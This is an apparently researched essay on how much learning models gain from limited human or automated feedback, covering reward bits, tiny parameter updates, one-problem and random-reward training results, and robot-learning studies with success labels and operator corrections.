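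How much a few thousand bits of feedback can improve a model also depends on where the model starts. They couldn't teach an untrained network English and arithmetic. But a pretrained model may already be able to solve a problem, just not reliably, and then the verdicts only have to indicate which of its existing behaviours to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took saved versions of one language model, OLMo-2 7B, from different points in its pretraining and trained each on simple arithmetic problems. Every run had 500 updates with four attempts each, so the verdicts carried at most 2,000 bits. A version from early in pretraining gained 0.4 percentage points on average, while one from the end started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points.

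The early version might have learned little because it almost never succeeded. But Mao and colleagues also found two versions that both started at 3.5%, and their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Something other than the initial score caused this difference. However, that score is based only on each version's single most likely answer, and the two may have succeeded at different rates on the varied attempts used in training. Some versions improved even when the rewards were random and so carried no information about correctness.

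The two arguments are compatible. Ord's figure limits how much a model can learn about a goal from its verdicts, while the reply concerns how much the model still needs to learn. Under both, pretraining has to bring the success rate above zero first, and the gains will be concentrated on the kinds of task that developers train models on. The disagreement is about how much verdicts can teach a model about tasks unlike anything in its pretraining. Saying that such a task is "only a few bits away" explains little if the only evidence is that training worked. The size of the smallest change to the model that produces the improvement would be an independent measure of that distance.

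### Training 13 numbers

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to make small changes to a large network. It freezes each original grid of weights *W* and adds a product of two much thinner grids:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Training changes only *B* and *A*. At rank 1, the smallest setting, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. That still comes to 3 million trainable numbers, or parameters, for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion.

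Thinking Machines Lab trained this model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight, within the noise of the runs. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its verdicts carried at most 320,000 bits. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-1 update's 3 million parameters could hold about 6 million bits. In supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce existing text, low-rank updates fell behind once they ran out of capacity. This contrast is consistent with the bit count, but the test isn't very demanding because even the rank-1 update could hold far more information than the verdicts carried.

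Morris and colleagues went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It restricts weight changes to fixed random directions and trains only how far to move along each one, with many layers sharing the same few distances. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 school-level word problems. The table shows the model's accuracy after reinforcement learning and after supervised training on worked solutions.

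| Trained parameters | Size of update | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 208 bits | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 bits | 95% | 84% |

The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper's text gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76% but its table of benchmark results lists 88.2%. The higher figure would reduce the 13-parameter gain from 15 points to about 3. The results for harder mathematics are more informative. The untrained model averaged 40.3% across six benchmarks. Training 13 parameters raised this to 50.1%, 196 parameters to 53.2%, and all 7.6 billion to 55.2%. Training only 13 parameters therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full gain.

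Anyone with the original model and the fixed random directions can reproduce the 13-parameter version from 208 bits, so the change that produced the improvement takes at most 208 bits to describe. This supports the claim that the pretrained model was already close to success. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions.

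A 208-bit update may take far more than 208 verdicts to find. The GSM8K run made three passes over the problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so a program graded 90,000 answers, more than 400 for every bit in the finished update. Many of those verdicts were predictable or repeated information from earlier ones, and finding good values for 13 numbers takes far more evidence than the 208 bits needed to store them.

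The size of an update is also a poor measure of how much information a model received. A single verdict can shift billions of weights slightly, and chance differences between attempts shift them too. Full training changes more parameters than TinyLoRA does, but the verdicts carry no more information.

The result may not extend to agents. All the tasks were mathematical, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

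### Choosing among finished runs

People can also use verdicts after training, to decide which of several trained models to keep. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among *N* candidates that are already fixed conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, because the choice amounts to a number from 1 to *N*. Choosing among eight runs, for example, conveys at most 3 bits about what the verifier wants. The limit covers only the choice, so anyone who sees every run's full score, or who used earlier scores to design the runs, learns more.

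A few bits can still make a large difference because they select among candidates whose ability comes from elsewhere. If one model solves every task and another solves none, a single bit can identify the better one. Picking one of 16 attempts at a problem takes at most 4 bits, and this kind of choice raised Together AI's coding agent from 42.2% to 59%. Twenty bits can pick one policy from about a million. But the bits help little if no candidate is any good, which is another reason the starting model matters so much.

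A developer may need many verdicts to get even one bit of information. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and another on 70%, and the developer wants to keep the better one. After 100 attempts by each, chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. With 400 each, the expected gap is about three times its standard error, which is enough for a fairly safe choice. That one-bit decision takes 800 verdicts, or about 67 hours of human grading at five minutes each.

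### Feedback that carries more than a verdict

Other kinds of feedback have higher limits. The table gives the most that one judgement could carry, if every possible answer were equally likely.

| Feedback | Example | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass or fail | 1 |
| Comparison | Which of two attempts is better | 1 |
| Partial credit | How many of 12 checks the attempt satisfied | 3.7 |
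| Mark of progress | Which of 100 steps first went wrong | 6.6 |
| Written correction | A 40-token comment | About 40 to 120 |

A comparison, like a verdict, carries at most one bit, but it can stay close to that limit when success is rare. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits, while a choice between two different failures may carry nearly one bit. The 900 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used to train a backflip carried at most 900 bits, or about 113 bytes, ignoring ties.

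Partial credit raises the limit on how much information a verdict can carry by allowing more than two outcomes. Ord doubts that this adds much, because a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but a model might extract only a few useful ones.

Marking the step where an attempt went wrong also identifies which part of the attempt to penalize. A person who has already spent five minutes reading the attempt may need only a few more seconds to mark that step. However, a training method that assigns a single credit to the whole attempt cannot use the mark.

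The range for written corrections comes from two estimates of how much information text contains, about 1 bit per token from Thinking Machines Lab and about 3 from Ord. Much of that information will reflect the choice of wording, as with worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn from the rest. After an attempt, the same model takes the feedback as input and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the revised ones. In one example, the model had to write a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The revised probabilities were lower mainly where the code was wrong.

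On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the method brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of the usual group method. It matched the group method's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Larger models benefited more, since a model must understand a correction to learn from it. In separate tests without written feedback, Hübotter and colleagues instead showed the model one of its own successful answers. Average accuracy over science and tool-use tasks rose from 66.6% to 70.2%, but the group method stayed ahead on biology. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses written solutions in a similar way and reports that its method learns more per token than reinforcement learning on mathematics.

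Software gave the feedback on the programming problems, as error messages and failed tests, and this took no human time. A person giving feedback would have to find the mistake and explain it, so cutting the number of attempts to a quarter would save human work only if each correction took less than four times as long as a verdict.

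## Large gains from very few labelled tasks, and what causes them

If a pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs, a handful of labelled tasks might be enough to bring it out. In one test, a model trained on a single mathematics problem scored about as well as one trained on 1,209 problems. In later experiments, much of a gain like this could appear even when the model's answers were graded randomly or incorrectly.

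### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics. Before training, it solved 36.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and averaged 17.6% over six mathematics tests. After training on one problem, it reached 73.6% on MATH500 and averaged 35.7% over the six tests. Training on all 1,209 problems in the pool that problem came from gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

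To choose the problem, the researchers first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and ranked the problems by how much the success rate on each had varied. The best result came from the problem ranked thirteenth. Finding it therefore took 1,209 labels, but a large gain did not depend on this ranking. Of the 14 problems they tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, including some from the bottom of the ranking. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. The model almost never produced the recorded answer to either, because one recorded answer was wrong and the other problem was too hard.

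The top-ranked problem asks how fast the wind must blow to put a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do every step except the last, which is to take the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.7). The recorded answer was 12.8, but 58% of the untrained model's 128 attempts gave 12.7 and only 6% gave 12.8. Correcting the recorded answer made little difference to the result.

The model learned to solve its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising. With the best training problem, its average score on the six tests rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Learning should have stopped once every attempt succeeded, but the researchers had added a small bonus for varied output, which made the model fail occasionally. Dividing credits by the standard deviation gave those rare failures extra weight. Late in training, the model still wrote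 readable solutions to test problems, even though its solutions to the training problem had become a jumble of languages around a correct calculation.

### One label, two million verdicts

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. The model performed best at step 2,000, after about 2 million attempts, each of which a program had compared with the same recorded answer. The run on 1,209 problems reached its best average at step 1,560, after about 1.6 million attempts. Training on one problem therefore required fewer recorded answers but didn't reduce the number of attempts that had to be checked. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't save computation either.

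One label is enough to grade millions of attempts only if a program can compare each attempt with it. If people had to judge the attempts, 2 million verdicts at five seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, even though all the attempts were at the same problem.

The experiment also used labels outside training. The researchers saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six tests, which together contain about 1,500 problems. A developer with only one labelled problem could not have chosen a version this way. Knowing when to stop matters most when training is unstable. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, began to get worse before step 200 in almost every run.

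### Sets of eight to a few hundred problems

Some models needed more than one problem, but for the three Qwen-based models in the table, training on 16 problems worked nearly as well as training on the full set. The table shows averages across six tests from the same study. The distilled model is a Qwen model retrained on long worked solutions.

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
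|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | – | 19.8% |

*Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of problems more systematically with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average scores on a slightly different group of six tests were 44.0% after training on eight problems, 48.4% on 16, 48.9% on 128, 48.9% on 256 and 49.6% on all 1,209. The researchers interpret the eight-problem result as falling below a critical threshold, but the evidence for a threshold is thin. About two-thirds of the drop from 16 problems to eight comes from two competition tests with only 30 and 40 questions, and the two scores are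 identical on the much larger MATH test.

The paper also offers a proof that the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired improvement. But the proof assumes that each update uses a problem drawn from the full range of tasks, so it bounds the number of updates but doesn't show that the same few problems can be reused for all of them.

The study also tries to reduce the number of verdicts, which is more useful for human verification. At each step, the model attempts every problem in a batch once, and the method then picks one for a full group of attempts. It favours problems whose past verdicts have varied, with a bonus for those it has rarely chosen and on which the model is uncertain. With 16 problems and groups of eight, a step takes 23 attempts instead of 128. The table compares average scores after equal numbers of graded attempts.

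| Graded attempts | All problems in the batch | One fixed problem | One problem chosen each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27.8% | 37.5% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 35.2% | 40.7% | 46.1% |
| 30,000 | 41.8% | 41.5% | 49.1% |
| 250,000 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 49.4% |

People would still need about 830 hours to judge 10,000 attempts at five minutes each. The fixed-problem run also levelled off six points below the run on the full set, a larger gap than Wang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues left out the bonus for varied output, which had added about 2.3 points in the original study.

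A small number in a paper's summary may count something other than labelled tasks. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) reports strong results from "only 128 demonstrations". The demonstrations were worked solutions, and the model also trained on the rest of a set of about 46,000 problems, for which it had reference answers. On the 128 problems, training pushed the model towards the worked solution and away from its own attempts, with a weight that decreased over time. This raised the average score on six tests to 42.4%, from 39.8% with reinforcement learning on the reference answers alone. The method needed far fewer worked solutions than earlier methods, which used them for all 46,000 problems. Worked solutions take far more effort to write than answers.

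### Gains without correct verdicts

Much of the improvement from training on one problem came from producing answers the checker could read, rather than from better mathematics. The checker required the final answer to be in a box, which the untrained model did in only 60% of its MATH500 solutions. About 40% of its solutions also ended in repetition, sometimes before reaching an answer. Wang and colleagues trained the model with a format reward, which rewarded any answer the checker could read, whether right or wrong. On the full pool, this raised MATH500 to 65.0% and the six-test average to 28.7%. The format reward alone produced about three-quarters of the gain on MATH500 and three-fifths of the average gain across the six tests. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem raised the average by 5.8 points more than rewarding readable ones.

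In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the link between reward and correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with each of several rewards, keeping everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
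| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, for half of all attempts | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. The random reward did not depend on the model's attempt, so it gave no information about correctness, yet the gain was almost three-quarters of the gain from true labels.

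These results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the flawed rewards, though smaller models were less likely to benefit from random ones. Two versions of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct labels. Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards. Training on one correctly labelled problem also often failed to improve models outside the Qwen family.

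Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a newer Qwen model. In *SARL*, they trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based on how the reasoning is organised, regardless of the answer. Software groups the steps of a solution by type, links the types that follow one another, and rewards tight clusters with short paths between them. The model's average score on four mathematics tests rose from 64.5% to 72.2%, compared with 71.7% for training on correct answers. Two other rewards that used no answer labels reached 71.1% and 71.5%. These four very different rewards produced scores within about a point of one another, so the correct labels can't have contributed much that the others lacked.

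### Why random rewards can help

The first explanation is that training reinforced something the model already did. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that 65% of its MATH500 answers did this before training, and that those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the flawed rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Prompting the model to write code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its scores.

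This habit accounts for only part of the gain. If each style had kept its original accuracy, a model that always wrote code would have scored 60.9%, 11.5 points above its starting score. Training with the random reward added 21.4 points, so it must also have made answers in at least one style more accurate, perhaps by making the model finish its solutions more reliably.

Credits assigned by coin toss should push an answer down as often as up, so it is less obvious how they could reinforce a habit. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each token. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08 before the rule stops the push. For a token at 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can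 reach, so the rule only limits its fall, to 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to favour the model's most common behaviour, and whether this helps depends on whether that behaviour is good.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping bias explains the gains. It argues that clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied, and that a stronger model benefits more because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

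Other researchers suspect memorisation, because popular test problems have been on the web for years and a model may have seen their answers in pretraining. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the internal activity of Qwen2.5 models and found that training on flawed rewards made the answers more predictable to the model but made its modelling of the questions worse. They identified a set of middle layers that triggers recall of memorised solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the memorisation explanation on newly generated problems and found that only correct rewards gave sustained gains.

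Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped some saved versions of OLMo-2 that Mao and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. The version from the end of general pretraining, which had gained 79.5 points with correct rewards, gained only 4.3 on average with random ones. A version saved shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training the model on selected, task-focused text, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards. Four of its eight runs accounted for that gain, rising from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. Across the twelve versions tested from this later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three.

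In the same study, the later, stronger model version gained more partly because its attempts were better and partly because it learned more from the same attempts. The researchers trained the two neighbouring versions on identical recorded attempts with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set of attempts. With attempts recorded from the earlier version, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With attempts from the later version, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9 points, respectively.

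In another test, random tokens replaced the arithmetic questions, leaving nothing to solve. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Cues about the kind of task and the expected form of the answer were evidently enough to bring out some of the model's existing ability. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have changed only superficially, for example by becoming more reliable at writing out answers it could already find.

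### What a claim of "large gain from little feedback" needs

A before-and-after score measures the effect of the whole training procedure. To find out what the verdicts contributed, a researcher needs a second run with the same tasks and settings but random rewards. The difference between the two runs shows that correct verdicts accounted for 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or about a quarter, and about 75 of the 79.5 points gained by OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, or nearly all. A single random-reward run isn't enough, given the spread that Mao and colleagues found.

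A format-only run measures how much of the gain comes from producing output the checker can read. For an agent, the equivalent run would reward issuing valid commands and submitting some result before time runs out. If that reward alone produces most of the improvement, the developer could probably have achieved it without any verdicts on whether the task was done.

The experiment should also include a second model family. In the one-problem study, the average score rose by 17.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 1.5 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised the Llama model's average by only 2.3 points, so more labels would not have closed the gap.

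Shao and colleagues also tested the models on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, which guards against memorised answers. Correct labels had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards had each added 10.2 points.

The starting score needs to be measured as carefully as the final one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4 points on MATH500 compared with the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a critique of these studies that a trained model should at least beat the original model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt. In the one-problem study, putting a solution to the sail problem in the prompt raised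 Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.4% to 37.4%, while training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. Training had a much larger advantage on the smaller model, which averaged 35.0% with training and 25.5% with the solution in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues give their untrained model's average as 37.8% in the text and 15.0% in a table, so the same final score represents a gain of either 12 points or 35.

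### Whether small sets are enough for agents

The small-set experiments all used mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response. Wang and colleagues did not test coding. Mao and colleagues tested short Python problems and again found that random rewards helped only later versions of the model, but those problems don't involve acting in an environment either. The agent runs with 1,700 and 4,500 software tasks show that sets of that size can work, but not how much smaller they could be.

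Agents may need more tasks. Training on a single maths problem worked only if the model could already solve it sometimes, and an agent may fail a long task on every attempt. A software task also involves one particular codebase and set of tools, so an agent that practises on it thousands of times may learn where the relevant files are instead of how to find them in an unfamiliar project. Computation is another obstacle. The one-problem run used about 2 million attempts, roughly 150 times the 13,824 on which Mehta and colleagues trained their coding agent. If each attempt took ten minutes, 2 million would take about 340,000 machine-hours.

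However, agents also fail in ways that training on a few tasks might fix, such as writing malformed commands or forgetting to submit the result. A small set could therefore produce large early gains that are only weak evidence of what longer training would achieve. A direct test would be to train copies of the same agent on, say, 16, 128 and 1,700 tasks, with the same number of graded attempts for each copy, and measure them on software projects absent from all three sets.

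## How much human judgement robots and simulated agents were given, and what it bought

Robots and simulated household agents rarely have a program that can check their work, so people have judged many of their attempts. The number of judgements in published studies ranges from a few hundred to more than five million. Some studies also show that the same judgements can produce very different gains, depending on how they are used in training.

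### DeepMind's simulated household

The largest collection comes from *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team used the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture, toys and food, which two players share for five minutes. The setter gives instructions or asks questions, and the solver responds. Setters could ask for almost anything, and their requests included counting candles, making a triangle out of white objects, and throwing a mirror out of the playroom.

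The agent first learned to be a solver by imitating recordings of two people playing. People then played as setters with the agent as solver. In some sessions a second person watched and took control whenever the agent was failing. Raters later marked the moments in the recordings when the solver moved towards its goal or away from it. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf counted as progress. Picking up a different object or knocking things over counted as regression.

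Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, or about 14 per session. Most sessions had only one rater.

The researchers chose marks because whole sessions are hard to compare. Two sessions may differ in room, requests and conversation, and even sessions that start identically soon diverge. Two moments in the same session are much easier to compare, and each mark implies such a comparison. A progress mark means that the situation is better after it than before.

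The reward model gives each moment *t* a utility *U*ₜ, based on everything seen and said so far. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the utilities of two moments in the same session into a probability that the later one is better. Training raises this probability if all the marks between the two moments show progress, and lowers it if they all show regression. It ignores pairs with both kinds of mark between them, and pulls the two utilities together if there are no marks. One mark therefore labels every pair with one moment before it and one after, up to the nearest mark of the opposite kind, although these pairs largely repeat the same information.

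The policy's reward at each step is the change in utility, *U*ₜ₊₁ − *U*ₜ. If picking up the duck raises the utility from 1.0 to 1.6, the reward is 0.6. If dropping it then lowers the utility to 1.0 again, the reward is −0.6. The rewards for a session add up to its final utility minus its initial utility.

Some training examples needed no rater. For about a third of the sessions, the software swapped in an instruction or a reply from another session. The result was almost always wrong, so it could be used as an example of failure.

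To train the policy, the researchers recreated the start of a recorded session and replayed the setter's instructions while the agent acted freely. The reward model scored the agent's actions. This let them reuse each recorded instruction without involving another person, but a recorded setter can't answer the agent's questions.

### What the marks bought

In live tests, people gave the trained agent an average of 3.5 instructions per session and judged whether it succeeded. Its success rate was 89%, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role. It did better and finished sooner than an agent trained only by imitation. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the agent's success rate after imitation had stopped improving it. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

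The researchers also trained a different reward model on the same marks to predict when a rater would make a mark. The resulting agent beat imitation but did significantly worse than the one trained on comparisons between moments.

A third group of agents learned from exact rewards, given by code that detected success on six scripted tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly on 162 difficult situations taken from sessions with people, where human judges decided whether they had succeeded. The code was accurate, but it covered only six kinds of request in fixed wording, such as "Put object X next to Y". It had no reward for building a tower of books, or for finding an object described only by its position. Abramson and colleagues suggest that these agents couldn't generalise to the variety of things people ask for. The learned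 reward was less exact, but it was based on examples of requests people actually made.

Marks have their own weakness because raters tend to notice what has just happened. If raters usually mark a certain action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal, for example when an unrelated object blocks the way.

The team also tested whether a second round of feedback helped. For one type of request, building a tower, they collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, had raters mark them, and trained a new agent. They then collected and marked 66,000 sessions with the new agent and trained again on all the data. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on the tower test. The second round increased the number of labels and also included newer ones, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

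Abramson and colleagues don't report total labour, but the session length gives a minimum. Every session occupied at least one person for five minutes, so the 364,690 marked sessions took at least 30,400 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, not counting the marking. The tower sessions account for about 10,000 of those hours. Raters could skim the recordings, so marking may have taken less time than playing.

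### Success labels and corrections on real robots

A person usually has to stay near a real robot to reset the scene and prevent damage, so many methods use that person for more than judging success. In HIL-SERL, a 2024 method, an operator presses a button when the robot succeeds. The robot also learns from demonstrations and from moments when the operator takes over, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes, so counting only the button presses would understate the human input.

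*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a study from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, combined the same ingredients in a much larger vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. The model was first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of the task at hand. After this training, the robot attempted the task, and a person labelled each attempt as a success or failure. During some attempts, an operator took over to correct a mistake.

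The method, called Recap, turns one label into a judgement of every action in the attempt. The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. In a successful attempt, the rewards still to come therefore count the steps left until success, with a minus sign. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this total from the camera images. Recap then compares its predictions 50 steps apart:

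advantage = rewards during the 50 steps + later prediction − earlier prediction

Suppose the value function predicts that success is 400 steps away, and 50 steps later predicts that it is 320 steps away. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the second prediction were 390, the advantage would be −40.

For most tasks, Recap labels the best 40% or so of the robot's actions "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy learns to imitate all of them given the label as input, and at test time the label is always "positive". Bad actions therefore remain useful as examples of what "negative" means. Operators' corrections always count as positive, which assumes that operators correct well. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for large mistakes, but an operator who takes over disrupts the attempt and does little to improve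 speed.

The team collected 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them for making espresso, and 450 and 287 for folding varied laundry. On both tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Throughput fell after the first round and reached about twice its starting level after the second.

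These attempts gave the robot both verdicts and examples of better actions, so the results can't show how much the verdicts contributed.

### Folding T-shirts with success labels alone

The task of folding T-shirts and shorts used no corrections. People found it hard to correct the robot as it approached the speed of an expert operator. The team collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and the only new human input to training was a label for the outcome of each attempt. Throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, though it had already been high after the demonstrations.

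Most of this gain was in speed, which the labels don't measure. When nine attempts in ten succeed, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, so 600 verdicts carry about 280 bits. But the reward also depends on the number of steps, which software can count. Once a person has confirmed that the shirt is properly folded, the step count is enough to tell fast successes from slow ones. For this task Recap labelled only about the best 10% of actions positive, because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

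The 600 labels also helped other training methods much less. The researchers gave the same data to two standard methods, and both struggled to improve on the starting policy. One succeeded reasonably often but folded more slowly.

In a second test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led it to fold the collar face down. After two rounds it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, each round used 600 attempts and no corrections, which would make the result further evidence for labels alone. The appendix instead lists about 1,000 attempts without corrections and 658 with them.

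More rounds don't always help. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted Recap to a humanoid robot that restocks crisps in a supermarket, and reported that performance began to decline with repeated rounds, as the robot's own attempts came to dominate the training data.

### Two operators for twelve robots

*HELP* (July 2026) aimed for human efficiency, which it defines as the improvement in success rate and throughput per unit of human labour and time. Two people supervised twelve robots. A floor operator reset the scenes and pressed a key when a robot was about to fail. A teleoperator, who stayed in one place with a virtual-reality headset, then took control of that robot and corrected it. Learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or months, so the teleoperator had no other duties. The floor operator watched many robots at once, noticed which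 failures recurred, and could recreate those situations to collect more corrections. The key presses also served as labels for training a model to predict when a robot needed help.

The robots practised four laboratory tasks. The table compares the policy trained on the initial demonstrations with the final one. The last column counts the recoveries the teleoperator demonstrated in each round.

| Task | Success rate | Tasks per hour | Recoveries shown |
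|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 | 201, then 242 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 | 168, then 134 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 | 352, then 300 |
| Place a beaker on a stirrer | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 | 230 |

Throughput rose by a factor of 1.7 to 4.2. Part of this gain came from the robots' own attempts. A robot may drop a beaker, pick it up and still finish the task, and a policy that imitates the whole attempt will learn the drop too. A model called VLAC-CUT therefore cuts each attempt into segments, keeps those that show progress or recovery, and removes idling and mistakes.

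To measure what these segments added, the researchers trained one policy on human recoveries alone and another on the same recoveries plus the segments. For a measure *M*, such as success rate, the human-supervision amplification factor is

*A* = (*M* with segments − *M* at start) / (*M* with recoveries alone − *M* at start)

In the second refrigerator round, both policies started from a 45% success rate. Recoveries alone raised it to 60%, and adding the segments raised it to 80%, so *A* = 35/15 = 2.33. Across seven such comparisons, *A* ranged from 1.50 to 3.00 for success rate (average 2.21) and from 1.20 to 3.43 for throughput (average 2.15).

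These factors are rough. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per policy. If each policy had 20 trials, the 15-point gain from recoveries alone came from three additional successes, and a fourth would have lowered the factor from 2.33 to 1.75.

The factor also leaves out much of the human work. It measures improvement per recovery, not per hour, and both policies came from the twelve-robot arrangement, so it doesn't measure how much labour that arrangement saved. VLAC-CUT used a dataset with 375,172 annotated points of progress. That annotation effort could benefit many tasks, but it is large compared with the few hundred recoveries collected for each task.

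### Pass-or-fail labels across 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) reduced the human role further. People first trained each policy with demonstrations and corrections. Operators then only labelled attempts as successes or failures, reset the scenes and watched for danger.

The policy learned by imitating successful attempts, and the failures determined which parts of those attempts it trained on most. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of video from just before the end, along with the robot's joint positions. It searched the successful attempts for similar moments and made the ten closest matches more likely to appear in training. A robot that often fumbled the charger would therefore train more on examples of successful charger handling, even if they came from a different robot.

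The largest run used 96 robots to pack a phone and its accessories into a box. They made 9,834 attempts in one working day, over about 660 robot-hours. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots not used in training. People steering the robots by remote control succeeded in only 75% of their trials. A person can recognise a well-packed box without being able to pack one reliably through a robot, so success labels can train a policy to outperform its human teachers.

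Success rates on four other tasks, with 16 or 32 robots each, ended between 93.3% and 99.2%. Across all five tasks, the average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%.

The study also varied the number of robots while keeping each robot's collection time the same. With 16 robots, the success rate on phone packing reached 86.7%. With eight, it fell below the starting level, perhaps because there were too few successes to cover the different ways of failing. At the rate of the largest run, 16 robots would have made about 1,600 attempts and eight about 800. This is some of the best evidence on how the gain grows with the number of labels, but a larger fleet also adds variation between robots, which may itself improve the results.

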